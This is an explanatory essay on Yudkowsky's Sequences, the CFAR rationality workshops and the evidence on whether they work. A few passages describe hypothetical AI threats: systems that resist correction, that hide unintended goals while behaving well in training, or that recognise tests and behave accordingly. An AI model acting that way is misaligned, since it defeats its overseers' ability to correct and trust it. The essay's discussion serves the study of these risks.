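*Mere Reality*, the fourth book, is mostly general. Yudkowsky argued that everything, including the mind, consists of physical parts, and that explaining a rainbow does not make it less beautiful. He also included a long series on quantum mechanics. The introduction to *Quantum Physics* on LessWrong calls the series essential but says the reasons for the digression are hard to explain in advance.

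In quantum mechanics, the wave that describes a particle can spread over many places at once, but anyone who looks for the particle finds it in one place. On the traditional account, usually called the Copenhagen interpretation, measurement makes the wave collapse at random to a single result. In the many-worlds interpretation, the wave never collapses. All the results happen, each in a different world, and an observer in any one world sees only that world's result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, the other worlds make it possible to remove randomness and action at a distance from physics.

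Ordinary experiments don't favour either many-worlds or collapse. Yudkowsky argued that probability theory favours many-worlds, because simpler theories should start with a higher probability. In the technical version of this principle, each extra binary digit needed to state a theory halves its starting probability. He regarded collapse as an extra rule with no experimental support. His guide to the essays, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, claims that many-worlds "wins outright given the current state of evidence".

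If he was right, physicists had been slow to accept a conclusion already available to them. In *The Failures of Eld Science*, a fictional lesson set in the future, one character explains that the old scientists had "no desperate need for an answer" because their confusion about quantum physics did no immediate harm to their technology.

*Faster Than Science* argues more generally that most of the work of finding a correct idea is done before a scientist thinks it is worth testing. Suppose the correct equation is one of the 4.3 billion that fit into 32 binary digits, and each is equally likely at first. Evidence has to multiply the correct equation's odds by about 480 million to raise its probability to 10%, when it may seem worth testing. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by only 81. The usual rules of science cover the experiment and leave the earlier work to the individual.

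Yudkowsky used Einstein as his example of someone who did this well. In *Einstein's Speed*, he wrote that Einstein developed general relativity with almost no new data. Einstein thought that a person in a closed room shouldn't be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was. He combined this with the other known laws of physics, spent years learning the mathematics, and wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted. He used it to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit only after that. Yudkowsky claimed that Einstein made no mistake along the way that further experimental evidence had to correct.

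That part was wrong. Aaronson pointed out in the comments that Einstein pursued an incorrect theory from 1913 to 1915. He gave it up partly because it predicted only half of the unexplained motion in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Another reader added that Einstein had also wrongly predicted how far the sun bends starlight, and corrected this before any expedition managed to measure it. Einstein did narrow the possibilities enormously by thought alone, but he still needed data to find his mistakes.

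Yudkowsky himself warned that we remember the people whose reasoning worked. One commenter asked what share of the people who tried Einstein's method had been right, and named Aristotle, Marx and Freud as possible failures. Yudkowsky advised readers to gather all the evidence they could in ordinary life, and to rely on pure thought only where experiments were too costly or dangerous.

He pictured advanced AI as such a case. When a bridge falls down, engineers study the wreckage and build the next one better. But if people could not stop or correct a powerful AI with the wrong goals, the first serious failure could leave them no chance to try again. The builders would need to get the design right before seeing it work, and have good reasons to believe it was right.

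How much this matters depends on what people can learn from weaker systems. If those systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, but harmlessly, researchers can learn from the failures, much as bridge engineers do. If the dangerous failures appear only when a system is strong enough to resist correction, experience with weaker systems will mislead researchers, and they will need to reason more like Yudkowsky thought Einstein did.

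### Books five and six: values and mistakes

The fifth book, *Mere Goodness*, concerns what people value and what an AI should value. It also gives general advice on making choices. One essay analyses gambles about which most people have inconsistent preferences, and another warns against breaking moral rules for a good cause, because people find excuses too easily.

Most of the essays on theories of value were written with AI in mind. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky considers a proposal to train an AI on pictures of smiling people to make it value human happiness. He warns that the AI might learn a different category that fits the same pictures, and then fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. *Value is Fragile* argues that a future could lose nearly all its worth if its designers left out a single human value. Without anything like boredom, for example, a civilisation might repeat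 one ideal experience for ever.

*Becoming Stronger*, the last book, begins with Yudkowsky's own errors about AI. *The final book of rationality* recounts that by 2001 he had accepted that AI could be dangerous but still wanted to start programming one. He changed his opinions in small steps when he should have stopped and admitted one huge mistake. The lesson also applies to anyone who has kept a failing project alive. Other essays in the book discuss very difficult problems and the lack of a school of rationality.

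### Psychology that failed to replicate

Yudkowsky finished the Sequences shortly before psychologists began repeating well-known experiments on a large scale. Many of the results did not replicate, including some he had relied on.

*Priming and Contamination*, in book two, describes research on how an arbitrary number affects thought. People who had just considered whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below 5°C were quicker to recognise words such as "snow", while those who had considered 20°C were quicker to recognise words such as "sun". This seemed to explain anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number a person has just seen. In 2019 the psychologist Adam Harris and colleagues reported repeated failures to reproduce a key result of this kind.

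Anchoring itself has replicated well. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues reported repeating 13 experiments with 36 groups of participants. The anchoring effects were larger than in the original study, but two experiments on subtle priming, one using images of a flag and the other images of money, showed little or no effect. A reader of the essay would therefore have learned about a real bias and a doubtful explanation of its cause.

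*Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* cites a finding that people who read balanced arguments on a political question become more extreme in their original views. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested this in three large survey experiments, published in 2018, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Participants generally moved a little towards the evidence they read, whichever side they started on. This result weakens one of the essay's reasons for pessimism, though the experiments did not test whether a course on bias makes people better at defending their mistakes.

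A third essay, *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, relies on experiments in which distracted people treated false statements as true. Yudkowsky took the experiments to suggest that people automatically believe a statement when they first understand it. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues found that this did not happen when people gained useful information from knowing that the statement was false.

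Yudkowsky reported what respectable journals had published, and few outsiders in 2007 knew how unreliable some of it was. But he often presented a single experiment as settled fact while teaching people how far to trust evidence. Bayes' theorem and the argument about wishes don't depend on the experiments that failed to replicate. The failures do give less reason to hope that a person can reason much better by learning a long list of biases, because some of those biases may not exist.

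### Confidence about physics and philosophy

Physicists still disagree about many-worlds. In 2025 *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers, of whom 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation and 15% favoured many-worlds. Yudkowsky might answer that a vote can't settle the question, and his position has serious defenders. In *Many Worlds in Context* (2009), the physicist Max Tegmark argued that only a small fraction of the usual objections to many-worlds are specific to quantum mechanics.

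Critics have mostly objected to his certainty. Rationally Speaking (2010), a blog on science and philosophy, declined to choose between many-worlds and Copenhagen because, as far as its writer could tell, both fit the data equally well. A LessWrong reader complained in *Seq Rerun Why Quantum* that there were other options, including theories with a single world and no collapse, and theories that treat collapse as a real physical process that equations might describe. The reader thought the essays showed that knowing about biases isn't enough to avoid them.

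This criticism is hard to answer, because Yudkowsky used the example to show that a careful reasoner can know when the experts are wrong. If many-worlds is only a reasonable opinion, the example doesn't show that. In *Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence*, one user suggested finding a substitute for each argument that depended on it. The point about the 4.3 billion equations would still hold, since it doesn't depend on which interpretation is correct.

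In a 2015 post, *LessWrong against scientific rationality*, the blogger Topher Hallquist wrote that "attacking mainstream scientific rationality was always the entire point" of the Sequences. That is an exaggeration, since Yudkowsky told readers to use all the evidence they could get, and most of the essays don't attack science. But Hallquist was right that the quantum essays encourage people to trust their own reasoning over a scientific community, and an amateur who does that will usually be wrong.

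Philosophers have a similar complaint. Yudkowsky presented a solution to the problem of free will that he called "requiredism", which philosophers would recognise as compatibilism, the old view that people can act freely even if physical laws determine what they do. His conclusions are often respectable, and in the 2020 PhilPapers survey about 59% of philosophers leaned towards compatibilism and about 52% towards a physical account of the mind. But a newcomer who reads only the Sequences would learn little about the best opposing arguments.

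### AI before modern machine learning

Yudkowsky wrote the essays when the most capable AI systems could do very little. He expected that building a safe advanced AI would require understanding its design in detail, and he looked for that understanding in probability theory and decision theory. The article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, on a wiki hostile to him, objects that researchers have tried Bayesian logic in real AI systems and that it does not scale.

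The Sequences have aged badly as a guide to how people would build capable AI. Today's leading systems are large neural networks. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, but they understand only a little of what those numbers do. A commenter on the forum that reposted *LessWrong against scientific rationality* joked that current AI depends on having so much data that nobody needs to understand anything.

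Yudkowsky thinks this makes the danger greater. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that companies grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and so can't choose what the systems will want. They repeat the argument from *Thou Art Godshatter* with new examples. Evolution favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, but their descendants eat ice cream and have invented calorie-free sweeteners. Training might likewise produce an AI that behaves well during training but has goals nobody intended.

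The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, reviewed the book in 2025 and found this comparison weak. Unlike evolution, AI developers can watch a system in many artificial situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can also shape its responses in detail and examine some of what happens inside it. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk* the same year, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to update their beliefs. She thought their case still depended on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, an assumption the book did little to defend.

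Collier's objection matters more for the lesson about Einstein, because gradually improving systems give researchers repeated chances to see what goes wrong. MacAskill's list shows that developers have better tools than evolution had, but not that they are good enough for a system that can recognise a test and behave accordingly. The comparison with evolution is a reason to check for unintended goals, but it can't be used to estimate how often training will produce them.

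Language models can explain in detail why the man with the Outcome Pump got a terrible result, and some critics take this as a sign that giving human values to a machine is easier than Yudkowsky suggested. He has since added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* denying that he ever expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble understanding human values. That is a fair reading of the essay, which is about how much a safe goal must contain. But with these models, a designer no longer has to write out everything people care about, and can concentrate on getting a system to act on what it has learned.

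### The 2015 preface

Yudkowsky listed five large mistakes he had made in the preface to the 2015 book. The worst was that he had explained the theory and neglected practice. He hadn't realised that the main difficulty in learning to think this way was working out how to practise it.

His second mistake, which made the first one worse, was to choose impressive, abstract examples instead of ones from daily life, because he wanted to help people solve big, difficult and important problems. Someone who plans to finish an essay by Friday will know on Friday whether the plan worked. Readers can't easily practise on the fate of humanity or the meaning of quantum mechanics, because it may take years for anyone to learn the right answer, if they ever do.

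He also thought he had written too much about belief and too little about action, and had organised the essays badly. His fifth regret was his open scorn for ideas he considered stupid, such as homeopathy. In 2009 he had wondered if some public contempt might do good, but by 2015 he took more seriously the danger of creating communities where mocking unpopular outsiders is normal.

Yudkowsky still believed the essays had helped a surprising number of people, although they "didn't work reliably". He wrote that CFAR was now working more systematically on the lack of practice. Eight years later, a reader asked in a comment on the preface whether anyone had fixed the mistake.

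## What CFAR's workshops taught from 2012 to 2020

Yudkowsky's biggest regret about the Sequences was that he had neglected practice. A reader can understand the planning fallacy and still miss a deadline. In *Participant Handbook* (2021), former CFAR instructor Duncan Sabien compared reading about a technique with reading about how to swing a tennis racket, which probably does little to improve a person's tennis. He wrote the book for people who had already attended a workshop, and warned that nobody at CFAR knew what happened to people who tried the exercises from the text alone. According to CFAR, the techniques in the book came from roughly the organization's first five years of research and development.

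### From minicamps to workshops

Salamon recalls that CFAR was still legally part of MIRI when it ran its first "minicamps" in 2012, and that they included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped the subject from the official programme. Some other classes lasted much longer. In May 2012 Salamon and Smith taught an exercise on conflicting goals as "Microeconomics 1: How to have goals". By November it was called "Goal Factoring", and it was still in the handbook in 2021.

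The $3,900 fee, about $870 a day, covered classes and a place in a shared house. CFAR rarely advertised. According to Jennifer Kahn's article, as excerpted by Isegoria, people usually heard about the workshops from colleagues at technology companies or through LessWrong.

The handbook has 13 core classes and 13 short "flash" classes. Instructors taught small groups, and participants practised many of the techniques in pairs. One of the first classes was usually Units of Exchange, which covered trading money, time and effort against each other. For example, a microwave that costs $110 more but saves a minute on each of 2,500 uses buys its owner about 42 hours at $2.64 an hour.

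At EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Sabien said in 2018 that the aim was to form true beliefs and to act effectively. Most of the core classes concerned action. Participants began with small, ordinary problems, which gave them quick results to learn from, unlike Yudkowsky's examples from physics. The approach also assumed that someone who had practised a skill on a messy kitchen could later use it on a problem like AI safety.

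After workshops, CFAR surveyed participants and talked to some individually, sometimes years later. Sabien used these reports, along with published research, to rate each class on a five-step scale from "preliminary/tentative" to "established and confirmed". Units of Exchange has the top rating because its economic principles are well established. The rating doesn't mean anyone had tested whether people spend their money better after taking the class.

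### Goal factoring

To see how the techniques work, suppose a software company offers a job to Maya, a third-year doctoral student in biology. She has two weeks to answer.

Goal factoring is meant to stop people from treating a decision as a choice between two fixed packages. Maya picks an action, finishing the doctorate, and tries to be equally willing to keep or drop it. She lists everything she wants from it, then imagines a button that would give her all those things without the doctorate. If she hesitates to press it, something is missing from the list. Once the list is complete, she looks for other ways to get each item, combines them into a plan and checks whether she can picture herself carrying it out.

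Maya's list includes time for research, a qualification and her supervisor's good opinion. She still doesn't want to press the button, and realises that she hates the idea of being someone who quits. When she adds this to the list, she notices that she could avoid quitting, at least for now, by asking the university for a leave of absence. She could also ask the company to wait six months.

Smith had used the method on grading, which took time he needed for other work. He graded partly to give students feedback and to find out how well he was teaching. He considered paying someone else to grade, and even assigning grades at random. He eventually gave students one test problem at a time, projected the solution, and had them switch pens and mark their own answers. After a few attempts, this gave him everything he wanted from grading for much less work.

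Sabien rates goal factoring "anecdotally strong", meaning that many participants found it useful but little or no formal research supports it. It works badly for anyone who leaves an embarrassing goal, such as wanting to look clever, off the list. Some options also can't be combined, for example if the company refuses to wait.

### Focusing

Maya may not know why she hesitates, and Focusing is a way to find out. Its purpose is to stop people ignoring things they have half noticed but can't yet put into words. The psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin developed it after he observed that patients who made progress often hesitated and corrected themselves, while those who already had a firm explanation for everything made less progress. He thought this difference between patients mattered more than the therapist's skill.

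In CFAR's version, Maya sits comfortably, thinks about the decision and waits for a physical sensation. She tries a phrase that might describe it, then turns her attention back to the sensation to see if the phrase fits. She may wait 30 seconds or more before trying another. When she says "I'm happy to leave", her throat tightens. The tightness stays the same when she says "I'm afraid of the new job", but eases when she says "I can't face telling my supervisor".

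Maya has learned that she dreads a conversation, and avoiding it is a poor reason to spend two more years on a thesis. But her relief shows only that the phrase matches her feelings. Even if she is sure that her supervisor will be furious, she may be wrong. Sabien gives the same warning, and adds that beginners who start with something traumatic can end up more anxious.

He rates Focusing "firm" because Gendlin studied many cases and then investigated whether the method worked. But CFAR taught only part of that method. Gendlin's original observation is also weak evidence for teaching it, since patients willing to revise their stories might improve anyway.

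### The inner simulator and murphyjitsu

CFAR's instructors used the term "inner simulator" for the wordless, automatic predictions people make from experience, such as where to put a hand to catch a falling pen. A person can consult these predictions by imagining an event and noticing how surprising it feels. Someone who has bought food for 25 guests might be a little surprised if ten came, and astonished if 70 did.

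Murphyjitsu uses this feeling to test plans. Maya imagines that she stayed at the university and still hasn't finished her thesis two years later. This doesn't surprise her, because her supervisor takes four months to read a chapter. She decides to ask him for firm dates before she turns down the job. Then she imagines that she took the job and left within a year. The most likely reason is that the job involved no research, so she asks to speak to someone on the team. She repeats the exercise until failure would shock her.

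The workshops tried to counter the planning fallacy. Sabien cites a study in which 37 psychology students predicted how long their theses would take if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Their average answer was 48.6 days, but the theses took 55.5 days on average. One LessWrong reader doubted that the students had understood the question, since in the worst case a thesis never gets finished.

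There is some research on the step in which Maya looks back on an imagined failure. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell and colleagues found that people thought of more plausible routes to an outcome when they imagined it had already happened. The psychologist Gary Klein has used a similar exercise, the premortem, with organisations. Sabien rates the whole class "firm", but acknowledges that murphyjitsu itself had no formal research behind it.

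Murphyjitsu depends on relevant experience. A driver who skids on ice for the first time feels certain, wrongly, that braking hard will help. People also have poor intuitions about large numbers. Both limits make the inner simulator a poor guide to existential risk. Even for her thesis, Maya would benefit from finding out how long the department's previous students took, a step that Murphyjitsu doesn't include.

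In the discussion of Salamon's 2022 essay, one commenter argued that better planning could even leave people worse off if it corrects only one of two errors that cancel out. Most people undervalue distant rewards. If Maya wrongly believes that she will finish her thesis in a year, the mistake may keep her working despite her impatience. If she learns that it will take three years, she may abandon a thesis that was worth finishing.

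### Resolve cycles

Maya now has several questions to ask and has put them off for a week. In a resolve cycle, she sets a timer for five minutes and tries to solve the whole problem before it rings. If she can't, she spends another five minutes listing steps that would each take five minutes or less. Then she does the most promising one. She writes to the graduate office about a leave of absence and learns that she can take a year.

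The exercise is for people who never start a task because they spend so long wondering whether it is worthwhile or whether they are ready. CFAR's instructors were surprised by how often it worked and could only guess why. Sabien suggests that with so little time at stake, people stop rejecting their own odd ideas and stop worrying about wasted effort. He also cites Robert Boice, who found that productive academics often wrote for at least 15 minutes every day, while less productive ones tended to write in longer, rarer sessions. Boice's finding supports short, regular sessions, but it doesn't show that people can solve hard problems in five minutes.

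Sabien tells readers that the most they can waste is five minutes. This is true if Maya uses the time to write to the graduate office, but she could lose more than five minutes if she uses it to resign.

### Trigger-action plans

Maya still hasn't asked her supervisor for dates, because she forgets at every weekly meeting. She makes a trigger-action plan, which links a specific event that will happen anyway to a small action that serves her goal. Her trigger is the feel of his office door handle, and her action is to think of the question. She rehearses the plan by closing her eyes and imagining the whole sequence ten times.

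Of the six techniques, this one has by far the most research behind it. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer developed it in the 1990s as "implementation intentions". In 2006 he and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 studies with a total of 8,461 participants and found that such plans improved results by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. If the results followed a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of the people without one. In the 34 studies of personal and health goals, the average improvement was 0.59 standard deviations.

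But CFAR came to teach a gentler version of the method. Gollwitzer's plans usually name the behaviour itself, and so did those in CFAR's early classes, such as a plan to take the stairs when you feel the door handle. Instructors later found that participants often felt the handle, took the lift anyway and scolded themselves. After that, they advised people to plan only to look at the stairs. Sabien got himself to use an expensive exercise machine by touching it every morning on his way out of the bedroom. The gentler version may well be better, but the results of the 94 studies don't automatically apply to it.

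One LessWrong user rehearsed closing a particular door properly, but still forgot when carrying something heavy, talking to someone or wheeling a scooter through. Practising each new situation didn't help with the next one. If a habit this simple doesn't carry over from one situation to the next at the same door, it is optimistic to expect more complicated habits of thought to carry over from household problems to AI.

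### Double crux

Double crux is meant to help two people who disagree find out what their conclusions rest on, rather than just repeat them. A crux is a belief that a person would have to change their conclusion over if they changed their mind about it. A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them.

Suppose Ana thinks free buses would reduce car traffic in their town, and Ben thinks they wouldn't. They first make the question precise by agreeing to count cars on the main bridge. Then each lists facts that would change their mind. Ana expects drivers to switch to the bus, and Ben expects the extra passengers to be people who now walk or cycle. The double crux they find is whether most of the new passengers in similar towns with free buses used to drive. Before looking for passenger surveys, each imagines getting the unwelcome answer, to check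 that it would change their mind.

Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that most were drivers, and Ben thinks 20%. They agree that if most were drivers, free buses have a 90% chance of reducing traffic in their own town, and that otherwise the chance is 10%. Their overall estimates are therefore:

Ana: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

Ben: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

If the surveys settle the question, both people will move to 90% or both to 10%. Sabien considers the exercise a success once two people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the facts.

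Many disagreements have no double crux. If Ana had ten modest reasons for her opinion, losing any one would hardly change her mind. People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe are often in this position, and the facts that would settle the question may not be available yet.

Sabien rates double crux "preliminary/tentative". One inspiration for it was Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start with the same assumptions and know each other's current estimates. Real people don't meet those conditions, and the theorem doesn't show that listing cruxes will bring them closer to agreement.

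Participants also had to assume that the other person was honest and intelligent, unless they had clear evidence otherwise. Sabien defends this with the example of a bag of marbles, 70% of them black. Someone who guesses black every time will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses white on a random 30% of the draws will be right only 58%. Every mistake counts the same in this argument, but in real life trusting one swindler may do more harm than wrongly suspecting several honest people.

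### How the AI purpose affected the general course

None of the 26 classes has AI or Bayes' theorem in its title. CFAR ran separate programmes on AI safety from about 2015, but Salamon says it kept explicit AI content out of the mainline workshop.

She wanted Bayes' theorem taught for the sake of the argument about AI risk. She also tried to keep control of the organisation, and her concern about AI affected which applicants she wanted to admit. She doesn't think Galef and some of the other staff shared this motive. CFAR's public statements changed over the years, and in late 2016 it adopted the slogan "rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk".

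The handbook is a poor guide to how much the AI purpose mattered, because that purpose could change who was admitted without changing what was taught. A general school might choose the applicants who had the most to gain, while a school that hoped to reduce AI risk might prefer a brilliant mathematician who was already doing well.

The handbook does, however, show some signs of the concern with existential risk. In at least four chapters, Sabien refers to the research on saving birds that Yudkowsky had used in 2006. One class is named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who would ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. The class applies his question to the participant's own life, and its reading list includes an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI. A participant who already feared AI might respond by changing careers, while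 someone else might think of an unhappy marriage.

Sabien admits that the Hamming class is based entirely on one anecdote, but sees no need for formal testing. He balances the anecdote with a story about the physicist Richard Feynman, who lost his enthusiasm for physics while trying to work only on important problems and regained it by studying a plate that wobbled as it flew through the air.

The class on "bucket errors" deals with existential risk more directly. A bucket error is treating separate questions as if they must have the same answer. Sabien's main example is a schoolgirl, Sally, who refuses to believe that she has misspelled "ocean" because she thinks one mistake would mean she could never be a writer. In another example, Bryce, a student interested in effective altruism, refuses to discuss existential risk with a friend, calling the subject a "Pascal's mugging", an argument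 that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

Sabien uses Bryce to illustrate how people avoid information that threatens their other beliefs. That may be true of some people, but Bryce's objection is also serious, and a student could learn from this example a reason to distrust the objector without considering the objection. The chapter also describes an atheist who is drawn to a church and avoids discussing it with a disapproving sibling, so its examples aren't limited to opinions that CFAR wanted to change.

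### What participants reported

Most participants at the workshop Kahn visited in 2015 were programmers in their twenties. Kahn's report opens with a class on "comfort-zone expansion", where participants try something they would normally avoid and see what happens. Smith told them that people think they act as they do because of who they are, but that "experience can edit identity". In the LessWrong post "The Happiness Code", a reader called Kahn's report mostly quite positive, apart from some eye-rolling about Yudkowsky, MIRI and the community's interest in polyamory and in freezing the dead for later revival.

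One participant wrote that CFAR's workshops had permanently increased their sense of agency, but that they would be surprised if most attendees had the same experience. A blogger who had learned murphyjitsu at CFAR came to use it routinely. Another person had refused to attend because the workshops seemed "far too culty". They got more from reading the 2019 handbook than Sabien expected readers to, finding that several techniques, including murphyjitsu and trigger-action plans, worked well whenever they remembered to use them.

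Others were less satisfied. One commenter thought the material was too strange for most of the public. A former participant who organised a local group wanted the instructors' notes so that people could repeat the classes at home. CFAR had supplied a booklet but, as far as the organiser knew, not the notes.

Salamon thinks the workshops often made people more alert and more able to reflect and choose for about four days, and to a lesser extent for several months afterwards. A few days away from work in a house full of attentive people might have much the same effect without any of the techniques. Participants could not tell from their own experience which part of the workshop had helped them.

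## Evidence on whether the training improves reasoning

CFAR has collected plenty of evidence that participants like its workshops, some that their habits change, and very little on how accurate their judgment is. People can enjoy a workshop, and even change their habits afterwards, without getting better at judging evidence. Those whose judgment improves may still not use it well on a research problem nobody has solved. Psychologists have tested related training more carefully, but mostly in courses that lasted about an hour.

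### Satisfaction and the 2012 trial

By the end of 2013, CFAR had asked participants in about a dozen workshops whether they were glad they had come. The average answer was 9.3 out of 10. CFAR also asked 20 randomly chosen people who had attended 3 to 18 months earlier, and the 18 who replied averaged 9.6.

Such scores mean few people regretted going, but someone can be glad they went because of the food or the company. One participant wrote in *Thoughts on the January CFAR workshop* that they loved being around people who wanted to improve themselves and the world, but admitted that this wasn't strong evidence that the workshop had achieved its goals.

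It is also hard to learn much by comparing attendees with non-attendees, because people who give up four days to study rationality were probably unusual beforehand. Researchers call this a selection effect and usually deal with it by assigning places at random.

CFAR ran a randomized trial once, at its first camps in 2012. It admitted 15 applicants at random, kept 17 others as a control group, and surveyed both groups before the camps and about a year later. Income, happiness and exercise did not visibly improve. Attendees did improve on short questionnaires about emotional stability (p = 0.002) and general self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability to solve problems (p = 0.007). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the camp had no effect.

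With groups this small, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was about one standard deviation. Hardly any course raises people's happiness that much, so the lack of other improvements is only weak evidence against the camps. The two gains are also weaker evidence than they appear, because CFAR asked about many outcomes. In 20 independent comparisons with no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. CFAR's staff said they had expected most results to be negative and had wanted to find out which questions deserved a better test.

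CFAR also interviewed applicants about intellectual topics before the camps and rated their answers for epistemic rationality. The ratings were unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR didn't repeat the interviews afterwards. Its only randomised trial of a camp therefore produced no results on epistemic rationality, the ability that was supposed to matter most for AI risk.

### The 2015 longitudinal study

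CFAR's largest published study of its participants had no control group. Keys (2015), who worked for CFAR, explained in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that a randomised study would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. Keys instead surveyed people about a week before their workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. They were 27 years old on average and had attended between February 2014 and April 2015.

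Some changes in the table are expressed in standard deviations. An increase of 0.45 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th to about the 67th percentile of the group as it was before the workshop.

| Measure | Change | Who wrote the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Use of effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | CFAR |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | CFAR |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | CFAR |
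| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Psychologists |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Psychologists |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Psychologists |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Psychologists |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) | CFAR |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) | CFAR |

The largest gains were on questions CFAR had written. CFAR may have known what its workshops were likely to change, but participants may also have learned which answers CFAR would approve of. Participants' ratings of how often they think in advance about the obstacles to a project, which the workshops teach them to do, rose by 0.48. Keys advised readers to put less weight on this result because participants may have learned which answer CFAR would approve of.

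Self-reports still contain some information, because people who call themselves happy on the scale Keys used also tend to seem happy to their friends. CFAR was surveying two friends of each participant as a further check, but hadn't finished when Keys published.

Income and working hours, which are harder to report in a flattering way, did not change significantly. The workshops may still have helped participants at work, since a year is a short time for income to rise and people who plan better may choose to work fewer hours.

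### What a control group would have shown

Participants' satisfaction with their romantic lives rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Keys found that this was mainly because the share with partners rose from 58% to 67%. Some single people in their twenties find a partner every year without attending a workshop, and the study had no control group to measure how many.

Keys argued that ordinary ageing couldn't explain most of the other changes. Conscientiousness, for example, rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at this age, compared with the 0.24 he measured. Participants who answered the second survey after 15 months also hadn't gained more than those who answered after six, though they should have if participants had been improving steadily for some other reason.

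That comparison is less able to rule out regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose how stuck a man feels in life goes up and down around a stable average, and he signs up for a workshop in a bad month. He will probably feel less stuck a year later even if he learned nothing. He might well have recovered within six months, before the earliest follow-up at 190 days. If other participants did the same, those who answered at six months and those who answered at 15 months would show the same false improvement.

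Many participants booked months ahead, so any who signed up at a low point in their lives had time to recover before the first survey. Keys also asked CFAR's staff whether people tended to arrive at a low or high point, on a scale from −10 to 10. Five replied, all stressing that they were guessing, and their average was 0.4, slightly towards a high point. If they were right, regression to the mean would have hidden some of the benefit.

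The people who never answered the second survey may have gained less than those who did. On a combined score, the first tenth of people to reply had improved by 1.29 standard deviations, while a line fitted to the later replies gave an average of about 0.43. When Keys used the later replies to estimate the missing answers, the overall improvement fell only from 0.54 to 0.51. Even if the missing people had not changed at all, the gains would be 69% as large as the published ones.

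So missing replies are a fairly small problem. The study makes it likely that people felt better about their work a year after a workshop, but the lack of a control group is a large problem, because without one we can't tell how much of the change the workshop caused.

CFAR surveyed its former participants again in 2016 and 2017, this time to find out whether they were doing more good. Of 894 alumni, CFAR (2017) counted 159 whose expected impact on the world had increased partly because of its programmes. Its own staff made these judgments, and about half the alumni hadn't filled in the survey. A person could also qualify by giving an extra $5,000 to effective charities, which is weak evidence of how well they reason.

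### Tests of judgment

The 2015 survey included four tests of reasoning, although Keys wrote that accuracy of belief was not a focus of the study. Because people might remember the questions, half the participants took each test before the workshop and the other half took it afterwards. This made the groups too small to reveal much. On three of the tests, including one on anchoring and one on overconfidence, the participants as a whole showed no significant bias, so Keys could not measure whether the workshop reduced it.

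The fourth was a puzzle about three people. Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, and Anne looks at George, who isn't married. The participants had to decide whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. The correct answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her.

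Before the workshop, 34% answered the puzzle correctly, and after it 43% did. If the two groups were about the same size, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26. In a 2012 survey, 46% of the LessWrong readers who answered the puzzle got it right, so it may already have been familiar to many participants.

Some participants noticed that CFAR put less effort into epistemic rationality. In *CFAR*, a blog post about returning to the workshops, Hoffman wrote that the classes were much better than in 2011 and taught things that worked. But he was disappointed that much of the material on epistemic rationality seemed to have been neglected, postponed or abandoned. He thought it was harder to teach than personal effectiveness, but potentially valuable for saving the world.

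### Why a good test is hard to build

The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak made the most ambitious attempt at a general test of rationality in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. Their test has 20 parts, takes about three hours and covers subjects including probability, scientific reasoning, overconfidence and financial knowledge. It deducts points for superstition and belief in conspiracy theories. They built it because they thought intelligence tests missed much of what people mean by good thinking.

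Scores on the full test still correlated at about 0.7 with scores on tests of cognitive ability, so about half the variation in rationality scores goes along with variation in ability. A school that admitted clever students would therefore get high scores even if it taught them nothing, and would need to test them before and after the course to measure what the course had taught.

But testing people twice has its own problems. Anyone who has learned the trick of the puzzle about Anne will solve it next time, without necessarily having got better at considering several possibilities. New questions avoid this, but they have to be equally hard. CFAR once gave some of Stanovich's questions to people at a LessWrong meetup and found that they already scored close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

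People also know to be careful when they take a test. Someone may avoid every error in an exam and then buy a house because of its pleasant kitchen. Test writers have to decide which answers are rational, which is easy in the case of Anne but much harder for a question about how much to save for retirement.

A critic on LessWrong asked why CFAR didn't track its results with a standard personality questionnaire and Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes. A CFAR employee who signed himself Dan replied that nobody had a definitive measure of rationality or was likely to have one soon. CFAR used standard questionnaires mainly as a basic check that the workshops were having some effect. He thought a person might become superb at solving practical problems and still get the same score on Raven's matrices.

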